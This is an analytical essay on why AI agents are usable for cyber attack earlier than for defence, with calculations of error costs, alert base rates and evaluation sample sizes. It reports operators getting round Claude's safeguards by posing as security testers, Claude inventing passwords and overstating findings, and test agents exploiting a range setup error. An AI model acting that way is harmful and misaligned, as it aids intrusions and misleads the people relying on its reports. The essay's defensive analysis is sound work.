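# Why cyber defenders need evaluation, control and predictability from AI more than attackers do

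## The claim and the background to it

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions, not only answer questions. With a command line and a network connection, an agent can now carry out much of a cyber attack by itself. Agents can also help defenders by reading security alerts, investigating suspected intrusions and, if permitted, acting to stop them. Since 2025, several researchers and officials have argued that an AI system that still makes mistakes becomes useful to attackers first, because defenders must know beforehand that it works, behaves consistently and stays within its authority.

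### What attackers and defenders do

An attack on an organisation usually begins with a search for targets. The attacker scans the internet for machines that respond, notes which software they run and collects the names of staff. The next step is to break in. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of the incidents at large organisations covered in the latest annual report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began in one of four ways: attackers exploited a flaw in a public-facing application, sent a phishing message, misused a valid account, or exploited a remote access service. The first machine they reach is seldom the valuable one, so they move through the network, gathering passwords and administrator rights as they go. Finally, they steal, encrypt or destroy data. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity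 Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) divides this sequence into seven steps, following a scheme that security specialists call the cyber kill chain.

Security operations are the daily work of watching an organisation's systems, investigating alerts, stopping intrusions and repairing what let them in. Monitoring software raises an alert when something looks wrong, and an analyst then decides whether it shows an employee logging in from a hotel or a thief using the employee's password. Real attacks usually make up a very small share of the events the software watches. Because this share, called the base rate, is so small, many alerts are false positives, meaning harmless activity that a system treats as an attack. When an alert is real, the team turns to containment, which stops the intrusion from spreading, for example by disconnecting a computer or disabling an account. The team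 then moves to remediation, which removes the weakness, usually by writing, testing and installing a software fix. Detection and investigation mostly involve reading, whereas containment and remediation change systems while people are using them, and this difference is behind much of the dispute about defensive AI.

AI speeds up the work of both attackers and defenders. The NCSC said in July 2026 that parts of an attack that once took weeks can now take minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency expects hostile actors to pursue much the same goals as before, with more speed, scale and efficiency. Defenders can use AI to summarise reports about current threats, sort alerts and look for signs of an intruder. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a joint piece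 by the NCSC and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, adds that they can use it to harden systems before anyone attacks them.

Defenders had taken up these uses unevenly by April 2025. Guo and colleagues found that defenders already used AI to detect threats and in security operations centres, the teams that monitor systems day to day, but did not widely use it to rank or repair known flaws. AI was more common in work that involves reading than in work that involves making changes, which fits the claim. But the pattern would look the same if the models of early 2025 simply wrote poor fixes.

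### How well agents attack now

AISI measures attacking skill on cyber ranges, simulated networks that experts build with a chain of weaknesses for an agent to find and use. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that, in results AISI published in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. These ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

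A harder test followed on 1 December 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a cyber range called Zero Energy, a corporate network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. The agents started with network access but no login, and had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator who controls the company's research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs; the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

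Those figures are striking, but no human or AI team was responding to what the automated protection on Zero Energy's computers detected. AISI had also switched off the models' own safeguards against cyber misuse, and a setup error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had planned. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. Tests by the company Irregular in September 2026 give his caution some support. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* records no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Haigh nevertheless thought it possible, "perhaps likely",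 that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees.

### How the claim arose

The idea that defence demands more reliability than attack is older than these results. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searched the literature for reasons why attackers or defenders might have the advantage in cyber conflict, and collected nine for each side. One of the nine favouring attackers is "Defense Requires Reliability". Lohn then asked how each reason would change as AI improved. The first step up from the AI of April 2025 on his scale is a system that is "reliable and independent", so he evidently thought AI was not yet reliable. He calls his assessments preliminary and uncertain.

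In the same month, Guo and colleagues wrote that attackers prioritise scale while defenders prioritise reliability. A cheap tool that often fails can still be useful to an attacker who wants to try thousands of targets, but it does little for a defender who must keep one network running. They concluded that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and the agents people build from them, would probably benefit attackers more in the short term. In September 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the point more generally, writing that reliability problems favour whoever can tolerate failure.

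Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the NCSC, a government agency, made the fullest statement of the claim in *One does not simply defend agentically*, published on 21 September 2026. It opens with a maxim that he credits to Halvar Flake, a well-known specialist in software flaws: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems." "Political" here refers to politics within an organisation. An attacker asks whether a given flaw has an exploit (code or a technique that takes advantage of it), or how to avoid detection, and a good enough tool can answer. A defender who wants to change a firewall needs other people to agree to the change and live with its effects. Even setting up a security operations centre takes a long time, Chismon notes in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, because the organisation must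 settle legal questions and policies and then export data from its live systems to a new platform before the team can act on anything.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the argument that leads from the maxim to AI. An attacker's technical work has a clear measure of success, such as whether the exploit works or the malware "calls home" to the attacker's server, and automated tools handle such signals well. Defensive work often has no clear measure of success, and it takes place on the live systems it is meant to protect, so a faulty patch can take down the remote-access service and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. Because the possible damage is large and success is hard to measure, Chismon argues, a human has to weigh each action and answer for it, so defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers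 can".

Chismon supports using AI for cyber defence. His agency is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the first requirement listed for Cyber Shield is reliable and explainable AI that people can use with confidence in live systems. Chismon's post offers a way to rate the risk of automating a defensive action, with predictability among the criteria, and advises organisations to start with low-risk uses such as summaries for human analysts.

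He also expected AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defence struggled to keep up. The day after the post appeared, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. But the NCSC has since reported a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026 onwards, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers combined software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models, or with access to AI services through illegal resellers, and some victims lost services or suffered a breach. The increase bears out the forecast that attacks would grow, but it doesn't show how quickly defenders are adopting agents of their own, or why.

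### The argument in five premises

Lohn, Guo and colleagues, CNAS and Chismon each supply a part of the argument. Assembled, it runs as follows.

1. A wrong action costs a defender more than it costs an attacker. A failed exploit often leaves the attacker free to try again, while a mistaken containment action can shut down the business that the defender is paid to keep open. The two sides therefore differ in error tolerance, which is how many mistakes a user of AI can absorb before the AI stops being worth using.

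2. An attacker learns from the attempt whether the AI worked, while a defender must find out beforehand. The attacker gets access or does not. If a defender's agent closes an alert and a quiet week follows, there may have been no intruder, or the agent may have missed one. So the defender depends on evaluation: testing, before and during use, that shows how often a system is right and how it fails.

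3. A defender needs the same behaviour every time, while an attacker can profit from variation. Predictability is how far a system behaves the same way in like cases, including when an adversary tries to change its behaviour. An attacking agent that takes a different route on each run may stumble on one that works. In Zero Energy the agents exploited the setup error, a fault in the range's router that let them forge connections from inside the network, and an attacker would count that as luck. A defender whose agent went through an opening that nobody had known about, even to do something useful, would have some explaining to do.

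4. A defender must keep the AI within its authority and answer for what it does. This calls for control: the limits, approvals, records, means of reversal and means of shutdown that keep an agent within its authority. Company boards, Chismon remarks, would see little difference between an attack that takes down their IT and a botched defensive action with the same result.

5. Attackers largely lack these needs. They have no duty to keep the target's systems running and no board to satisfy.

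The conclusion is that the same AI is usable for attack earlier than for defence, and that defenders adopt it more slowly.

The argument depends on the fifth premise, and on the word "largely" in it. If attackers needed as much evaluation, predictability and control as defenders do, the first four premises could not produce a gap between the two sides. Chismon's own example of an attacker's problem, how to avoid detection, shows that a clumsy agent can harm attackers too. Attackers' measures to avoid being noticed, identified or caught are called operational security. In Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies to Chismon that an agent which exposes its operator can lead to arrest, a penalty engineers don't usually face for a broken firewall rule. The security scholar Lennart Maschmeyer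 goes further and treats the need for control as a basic constraint on attackers.

A simple model helps to show what the conclusion would mean in practice. Suppose that an agent's reliability at some task can be put on a single scale. Attackers find the agent worth using once it reaches level *a*; defenders can let it act on live systems once it reaches a higher level *d*. If reliability improves by an amount *g* each year, and defenders need a further time *t* to satisfy themselves that the agent really has reached *d*, then their delay behind the attackers is

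delay = (*d* − *a*) / *g* + *t*.

Faster progress in AI makes the first term smaller. It doesn't shorten *t*, the time that testing and approval take, and may even lengthen it if each new model has to go through the process again. An attacker has almost no equivalent of *t*, because they can test an agent by using it in a real attack. Reliability in practice is not a single number, and *d* varies a great deal from task to task. An agent that summarises threat reports for an analyst can be wrong fairly often and still be useful. The claim is therefore much stronger for agents that can act than for agents that only advise.

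The model also separates the reliability of AI from the question of who may authorise it to act. Lohn, Guo and colleagues and CNAS write about the unreliability of present AI, which better AI could fix. Chismon, following Flake, also writes about organisations. Someone would have to authorise even a near-flawless agent before it could disconnect a hospital's computers, and someone would have to answer for the result. On Zero Energy, AISI's agents went from no successes with one model to an unbroken run of successes with the next generation. If defensive agents improve at a similar pace, the objection that AI makes too many mistakes will weaken quickly, but organisations will still have to decide who may let it act.

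### Three claims that resemble it

According to a much older saying, an attacker needs to succeed only once, whereas a defender must succeed everywhere. The Cipher Brief traces it to *Computers at Risk*, a 1991 American report, which observed that an attacker has to find only one vulnerability while the security specialist must guard against them all. The saying is about the number of vulnerabilities, and it was true long before AI agents existed. The argument from reliability would apply even to a network with a single entry point. An agent that gets in on half its attempts is useful to an attacker, but one that blocks intruders half the time and staff the other half is not useful to a defender. Lohn also lists the two ideas under separate headings.

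The conclusion would follow even for a model equally skilled at attack and defence. People also say that AI models are better at attacking, and they may be, but the five premises don't assume it. Defenders use attacking skills too. ITPro mentions two examples from the NCSC: penetration testing (an authorised attack on one's own systems) and the hunt for unknown vulnerabilities. Organisations test applications before they go live and pass any flaws to the developers to fix. Defenders can use attacking skills early because a mistake at that stage breaks nothing that anyone relies on. Success on AISI's ranges is evidence only of how well models attack, not of how well the same models would choose which computer to disconnect.

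The third claim is that attackers will win overall. This claim is about the offence-defence balance, which is how the cost and success of attacking compare with those of defending. Slow adoption of AI agents is only one factor in that balance. Lohn lists nine factors that favour defenders, including that they determine the digital terrain, can observe their own networks, and may have several layers of protection that an attacker must penetrate. He finds no single answer to whether AI will favour offence or defence. Guo and colleagues expect AI to benefit attackers in the short term, but think a coordinated effort could eventually shift the balance towards defenders.

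Defenders can also act without waiting for AI. Folha de Pernambuco notes that none of the vulnerabilities in the attacks the NCSC has reported since September was new; attackers had become able to try them faster and more persistently, at low cost. An organisation can close many such openings with decades-old measures, by disconnecting systems that don't need to be on the internet and installing fixes promptly. Chismon advises defenders to keep doing this work "the traditional way" while research on defensive agents continues.

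## What a wrong action costs each side

The first premise is that a wrong action harms a defender more than it harms an attacker. Two short calculations quantify this. The first gives the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get in. The second gives how sure a defender must be that an attack is real before letting software respond on its own.

### Attackers who can try again

Suppose that an AI agent succeeds in a given attack with probability *p*, and so fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, the agent fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

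1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attacker whose agent succeeds in 5% of attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 60 attempts. If the agent succeeds in only 1% of attempts, the attacker needs about 300 for the same chance. Software makes repeated attempts cheap. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 60 runs would cost about $10,000.

Here *p* is the chance of completing a whole attack. An attacker has to get past every defence in a campaign, as Lohn points out, but often needs only one campaign to work. If an attack has five steps and the agent completes each one 55% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 5% of the time. An agent that is mediocre at every step can therefore be worth running 60 times.

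An attacker's attempts are often not independent, though. Lohn imagines a defending AI that has blocked a million ways into a network and a weaker attacking AI that knows only a thousand. If each AI found its methods at random, the defender might well have missed one of the thousand, and the attacker would get in. But if the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one finds, all thousand attempts fail.

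The same thing can happen with *p* = 5%. Suppose one network in twenty has a weakness that the agent always finds, and the other nineteen have none. Sixty attempts on one randomly chosen network still have only a 5% chance of any success, because every attempt is against the same defences. Sixty attempts on sixty different networks raise that chance to about 95%. A criminal who will rob anyone therefore gains far more from repetition than a spy who must break into one particular ministry. Lohn adds that some attackers work to a deadline, and that others need more than one success because they must get back in each time the defender throws them out. A failed attempt can also expose the attacker, which makes the next one harder.

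### Two campaigns full of mistakes

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign carried out mostly by its own AI. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. To get round Claude's training against harmful behaviour, the operators claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests.

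Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence it worked for one to four hours, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that humans made four to six critical decisions per campaign.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made data up. Some of the passwords it claimed to have obtained didn't work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Even so, Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. If a handful means three to six, the campaign failed against at least four in five of its targets but still gave the group access to organisations worth spying on.

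A made-up password led to a failed login and some checking for these operators. A defender's agent that invented evidence of a break-in might have locked out an employee in response. The case is good evidence that an attacker can work with an AI that makes many mistakes, but weak evidence of how much those mistakes hindered the attacks. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, and it doesn't distinguish the intrusions that failed because of Claude's errors from those that good defences stopped.

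The second campaign was cruder and much wider. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, thinks the attacker was one person or a small group seeking money. The attacker used automated tools to find management pages that owners had left exposed to the internet and try commonly reused passwords on them, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. At least two commercial AI services helped to write the tools and plan the attacks. The attacker then moved from the firewalls into internal networks and stole the complete database of login credentials at several organisations.

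The attacker failed at almost anything harder. The AI-written tools broke down in unusual cases, and the attacker couldn't adapt a plan when the target differed from what the AI had predicted. Attempts to exploit known flaws failed because the flaws had been fixed, the ports were closed or the target ran the wrong operating system. In notes on one victim, the attacker described its key systems as "well-protected". After such failures, the attacker usually looked for an easier target.

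The attacker gained little by retrying against a well-protected network but succeeded hundreds of times by trying elsewhere, as the calculation with the twenty networks would suggest. AWS doesn't say how many firewalls the attacker tried, so the success rate could have been tiny. It is also unclear how much the AI helped, since criminals were guessing passwords in bulk long before it existed. Amazon infers that it helped a lot because the attacker had modest skill but many tools.

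Attackers can also use AI to repeat a single part of an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection. The group lost little more than computing time on each unsuccessful version.

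### When automatic action pays

When an alert arrives, a defender's agent can either act on it, for example by disconnecting a computer, or do nothing. Let *q* be the chance that the alert is real, *C* the cost of acting on a false alert, and *L* the loss prevented by acting on a real one. If the action comes too late to stop all the damage from an intrusion, *L* includes only the damage it prevents. Disconnecting an infected computer also takes it away from its user, and the cost of that is subtracted from *L*.

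If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *q*)*C*. If it does nothing, the expected loss is *qL*. Acting is better when

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*C*,

and moving the terms in *q* to one side gives

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a wrong disconnection does as much harm as a real intrusion, the agent should act only when the alert is more likely than not to be real. If the wrong disconnection does ten times as much harm, the alert needs to be about 91% likely to be real. If it does a hundredth as much harm, a 1% likelihood is enough.

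The attacker's choice has the same form, with *C* as the cost of a failed attempt and *L* as the gain from a successful one. If a failure costs $168 and a success brings in $100,000, an attempt pays whenever its chance of success is above about 0.17%. The possibility of exposure would add to the cost of failure and raise that threshold. The first premise therefore rests on two ratios. An attacker's failure usually costs little compared with what success would bring, while a defender's wrong action can cost as much as the attack it was meant to stop, or more.

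### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate detector can leave *q* close to zero. Take a network with a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises 9.9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so the chance that any given alert is real is

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

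An agent that acted on every alert would be wrong about 99 times in 100. By the threshold above, this would be worthwhile only if acting on a real alert prevented a loss about 100 times as large as the loss a wrong action causes.

Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small site with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. If the detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless events, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The detection rate mattered much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would still have about 58% real alarms.

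Axelsson assumed the figure of two intrusions a day, and he had to borrow his evidence on how people react to false alarms from other fields, namely power stations, paper mills and ships. That evidence suggested that most operators would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false. He also expected faster computers to produce more harmless records without a matching rise in attacks, which is harder to rely on now that AI makes attacks cheaper. But even if malicious events rose from 10 in a million to 100, *q* in the first example would rise only to about 9%.

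Sending every alert to a person is also expensive. At ten minutes each, the thousand or so alerts in the example would occupy 21 analysts for an eight-hour day. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless.

An AI agent can help by investigating alerts before anyone acts on them. Suppose it confirms 95% of the real alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About 9.4 real alerts and 10 false ones remain, and *q* rises from 1% to about 48%. However, the agent also dismisses one real alert every two days. The improvement also assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent of the detector's. If an administrator's unusual but legitimate work triggers a false alert, the agent may well misjudge it too, and then the second check adds much less.

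A single accuracy figure is therefore easy to misread. Donoso (2026), in *The AI Efficacy Asymmetry Problem*, argues that an 80% success rate is great for an attacker, while a 20% failure rate is risky for a defender whose agent can take containment actions. Donoso, an executive at Beazley Security, warns that such an agent might disconnect the server that checks everyone's logins, or disable the chief executive's account because the chief executive had reported a phishing email.

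The examples are plausible, but 80% could mean very different things. If 80% of the alerts an agent acts on are real, the agent might be well worth having, because acting is worthwhile whenever the loss prevented is more than a quarter of the loss a mistake causes. An agent that judges 80% of all events correctly would be useless if only 10 in a million events were attacks, because it would raise about 200,000 false alarms to catch eight of them.

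### How large a defender's mistake can be

The worst recent example of a defensive mistake was an update from CrowdStrike, and it involved no AI agent. CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. Its sensor, the part installed on each computer, has access to the core of the operating system, so a fault in it can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, as part of its regular operations, to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

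Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage took down 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Axios' *CrowdStrike changes internal testing after global outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike: Content validation bug led to global outage* reports that the outage disrupted services at organisations including hospitals and airlines.

The fault was small. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update's format called for 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the twenty-first, so the sensor never had to read it. The new update required a particular value, so the sensor tried to read it from beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

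CrowdStrike had tested the software both manually and automatically, but the tests accepted any value for the twenty-first input. The program that checked each update before release was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 inputs. Several similar updates had already gone out without trouble. CrowdStrike also did not release the update in stages. Starting with a few machines could have revealed the crash before it spread. The company has since added staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive updates.

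An action can take days to undo even when it is cancelled quickly. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it (SiliconANGLE, 2024), but this was too late for machines that had already crashed. Ten days after the release, about 99% of the sensors were back online, which CrowdStrike describes as close to the normal weekly variation.

Lohn cites the outage as an example of why defence requires reliability. It also shows why a defender can't assume mistakes will be independent. Every affected computer received the same faulty instruction, so they failed together. An agent with administrator rights over an entire network could cause a similar failure on a smaller scale by applying one wrong conclusion to every machine it manages.

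Most wrong containment actions do far less damage than this, such as cutting off one laptop for an hour. But the *C* in the threshold is an average, and rare disasters can account for most of it. Suppose a wrong action usually costs $1,000, but one in a thousand costs $10 million. The average cost is then about $11,000. With $10,000 at stake in a real intrusion, an agent should wait until it is 52% sure before acting, but one that considered only the usual cost would act at 9%. A defender who has tested an agent on a few hundred cases may never have seen one of the rare mistakes that make up most of the average cost.

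A wrong action may also make defenders trust the agent less. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, a personal blog post, argues that people forgive human mistakes more readily than automated ones. It suggests that an analyst who disconnects the wrong computer has to explain what happened, whereas an agent that does the same tends to be removed from live operations. If so, one bad mistake also deprives the defender of the good the agent would have done afterwards.

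### When doing nothing costs more

An agent can also be wrong to leave an alert alone, and a missed intrusion may do far more harm than a false alarm. This is a serious objection to the premise. It succeeds when *L* / *C* exceeds (1 − *q*) / *q*, the threshold above which acting beats waiting. The table applies this threshold to three actions with invented costs, first when 1% of alerts are real and then when an investigation has raised the figure to 48%.

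| Action | Cost if wrong (*C*) | Loss prevented if right (*L*) | Threshold for *q* | Act at 1%? | Act at 48%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one office laptop | $200 | $50,000 | 0.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Disable an account that several business programs use | $20,000 | $200,000 | 9% | No | Yes |
| Disconnect the server that checks everyone's logins | $2 million | $1 million | 67% | No | No |

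The objection is right about the laptop, even though 99 alerts in 100 are false. It could also be right about the login server. If disconnecting the server would prevent a loss of $10 million, the threshold for doing so falls from 67% to 17%, and an alert that investigation has not ruled out is enough to justify it.

Recent thefts suggest that *L* can be very large. Anthropic reports that in 2026, criminals using Claude stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another case it reports, attackers used a single stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. When attackers move that fast, waiting for a person to decide gives them time to do more damage. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show how bad a missed intrusion can be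 but can't be used to estimate the average loss.

The threshold can also make automatic action look better than it is, because it treats each alert separately. In the example with a thousand false alerts a day, disconnecting a laptop for each would cost $200,000 a day. If the ten malicious events belong to one intrusion, stopping it saves $50,000 in total, not $50,000 per event. Disconnecting a thousand people every day would also cost more than a thousand times as much as disconnecting one, because colleagues could no longer cover for each other.

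Defenders often get more than one chance too, and each one improves their overall odds. If an intruder has to take ten steps and each has an independent 10% chance of setting off an alert that leads to the right response, the defender has about a 65% chance of stopping the intruder at some point. Ignoring one doubtful alert therefore risks less than the full loss. But an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may look like an ordinary employee at every step, and a three-hour attack leaves little time for a second chance.

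Defenders can therefore tolerate fewer wrong actions than attackers can when those actions affect systems that many people share, unless the attack threatens an even larger loss. When an action is minor, local and quick to undo, a defender can be wrong nearly as often as an attacker, provided that there aren't thousands of false alarms.

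## Evaluation: how each side learns whether its AI works

The threshold for automatic action helps a defender only if they know how often the agent judges alerts correctly. The second premise is that an attacker doesn't need to know this, because they can usually tell from the attack itself whether the agent succeeded.

### How an attacker finds out

An attacker can tell that an exploit worked because it gives them something they lacked before, such as a command line on the target machine or a file of passwords. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) call such a signal a strong verifier, because it leaves little doubt that the attempt succeeded. The attacker can discard the failures without understanding them and use the successes to improve the AI agent. Wei and colleagues tested this with a modest open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder,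 on hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. Their methods included repeating attempts, rewriting the agent's instructions after a failure and retraining the model on its own successes. With eight hours of computing on one high-end processor and no outside help, they raised its success rate by more than 40% relative to its starting level.

Some targets don't allow this because earlier attempts change how they respond. A login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, for example, so the attacker may get only one good try and has to practise elsewhere first. A failed attempt is also hard to interpret, since the flaw may be absent or the agent may have bungled the exploit. *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (Montenegro, 2026), by an analyst at the technology advisory firm Futurum, points out that a successful exploit proves a system is vulnerable,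 but a failed one never proves it is safe. This is a bigger problem for defenders, who need proof that a system is safe, than for attackers, who only need to find a way in.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar imbalance in research on attacks against AI models themselves. Researchers can publish an attack that breaks one version of one model, but they expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it.

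### Why a quiet week proves little

Suppose an intruder gets into a network in 2% of weeks. One agent catches 90% of intruders and another catches 50%. The better agent will catch nobody in 98.2% of weeks, and the worse one in 99%. A week without a catch is only slightly more likely with the worse agent, so it hardly helps the defender tell them apart. Even a whole year without a catch has a 39% chance with the better agent and a 59% chance with the worse.

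The defender will learn of some missed intrusions later. Criminals who encrypt a company's files send a ransom note, but the company may never discover a spy who copies its email. The list of known misses therefore leaves out the most careful intruders.

A good result on one network may not hold on another, because normal activity differs between them. A login at three in the morning is ordinary at a hospital but odd at a primary school. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) adds that a defender almost never knows a network's complete state, and that both users and adversaries keep changing how the network behaves. Some adversaries do this on purpose. One Russian operation rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, which in effect made the product's last test out of date.

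### How many trials a defender needs

Suppose a defender wants 95% confidence that an agent makes fewer than one error in 1,000 decisions. If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the agent would get through *n* independent decisions without an error with probability 0.999ⁿ. The defender needs enough decisions to bring that probability down to 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

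That is about 3,000 trials without an error, or about 4,700 if the agent makes one error. For other small error rates, the number of error-free trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

A perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out a high error rate. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that an AI agent correctly sorted all six invented alerts it was given, and takes this as a sign that AI can reduce missed detections. An agent that misjudged 39% of alerts would still get all six right about once in 20 tries.

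The choice of trials also matters, because false alarms and missed intrusions are different errors and each needs its own test. The table uses the earlier example of a network with 1,000 false alerts a day and assumes that it has five real intrusions a year.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed | Time to collect that many harmless alerts | Time to collect that many intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
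| 1 in 10 | 29 | 42 minutes | 6 years |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 hours | 60 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 days | 600 years |

Harmless alerts are plentiful, since large security operations centres often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, according to *CORTEX* (2025). Someone still has to confirm that each one is harmless, and checking 3,000 alerts at ten minutes each would take 500 hours. An organisation can manage that much work, but it cannot wait 600 years to collect enough intrusions of its own, so it has to measure missed intrusions using attacks that were staged or happened elsewhere.

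### Replaying recorded attacks

One way to get more attacks to test on is to stage one, record the network while it happens, then play the records back through monitoring software and see what the agent decides. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a test called ALERT-BENCH this way in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. It covers four days and 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. The agent received one alert at a time, searched the surrounding records for evidence, then either dismissed the alert or passed it to a human analyst.

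Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best design wrongly dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst dismissed 70.2%. Many of these errors followed a search that returned nothing. Four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which they had found no records, although an empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. This problem is easy to overlook because dismissing an alert after an empty search is usually correct. It was correct 937 times and let an attack through 211 times.

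Asking the agent to review its own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. One review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 right ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a better system. One agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it on the evidence alone, and a third decides, requiring stronger proof to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. On the same alerts and with the same model, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, this system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed on about 1% of the harmless ones. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from how people had organised the agent, not from a limit on what AI could do. The replay exposed that failure and guided the repair. A recorded attack with known answers thus gives defenders at least part of the clear signal of success that attackers have, which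 Montenegro argues better models alone can't provide.

The low miss rate deserves some caution, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning. Of the other five, the new system missed four. As Tsegai and colleagues say, five alerts are too few to support a conclusion. But two of the five were about an intruder gaining administrator rights, which a defender would very much want to catch. On a second recording, with a wider range of attacks, the system missed one attack alert in 20.

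The mix of alerts also makes the result look better than it is. In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of all alerts were real, and about 95% of the alerts the new system passed to analysts were real. If only 1% of all alerts were real, the same error rates would lower that 95% to about 45%.

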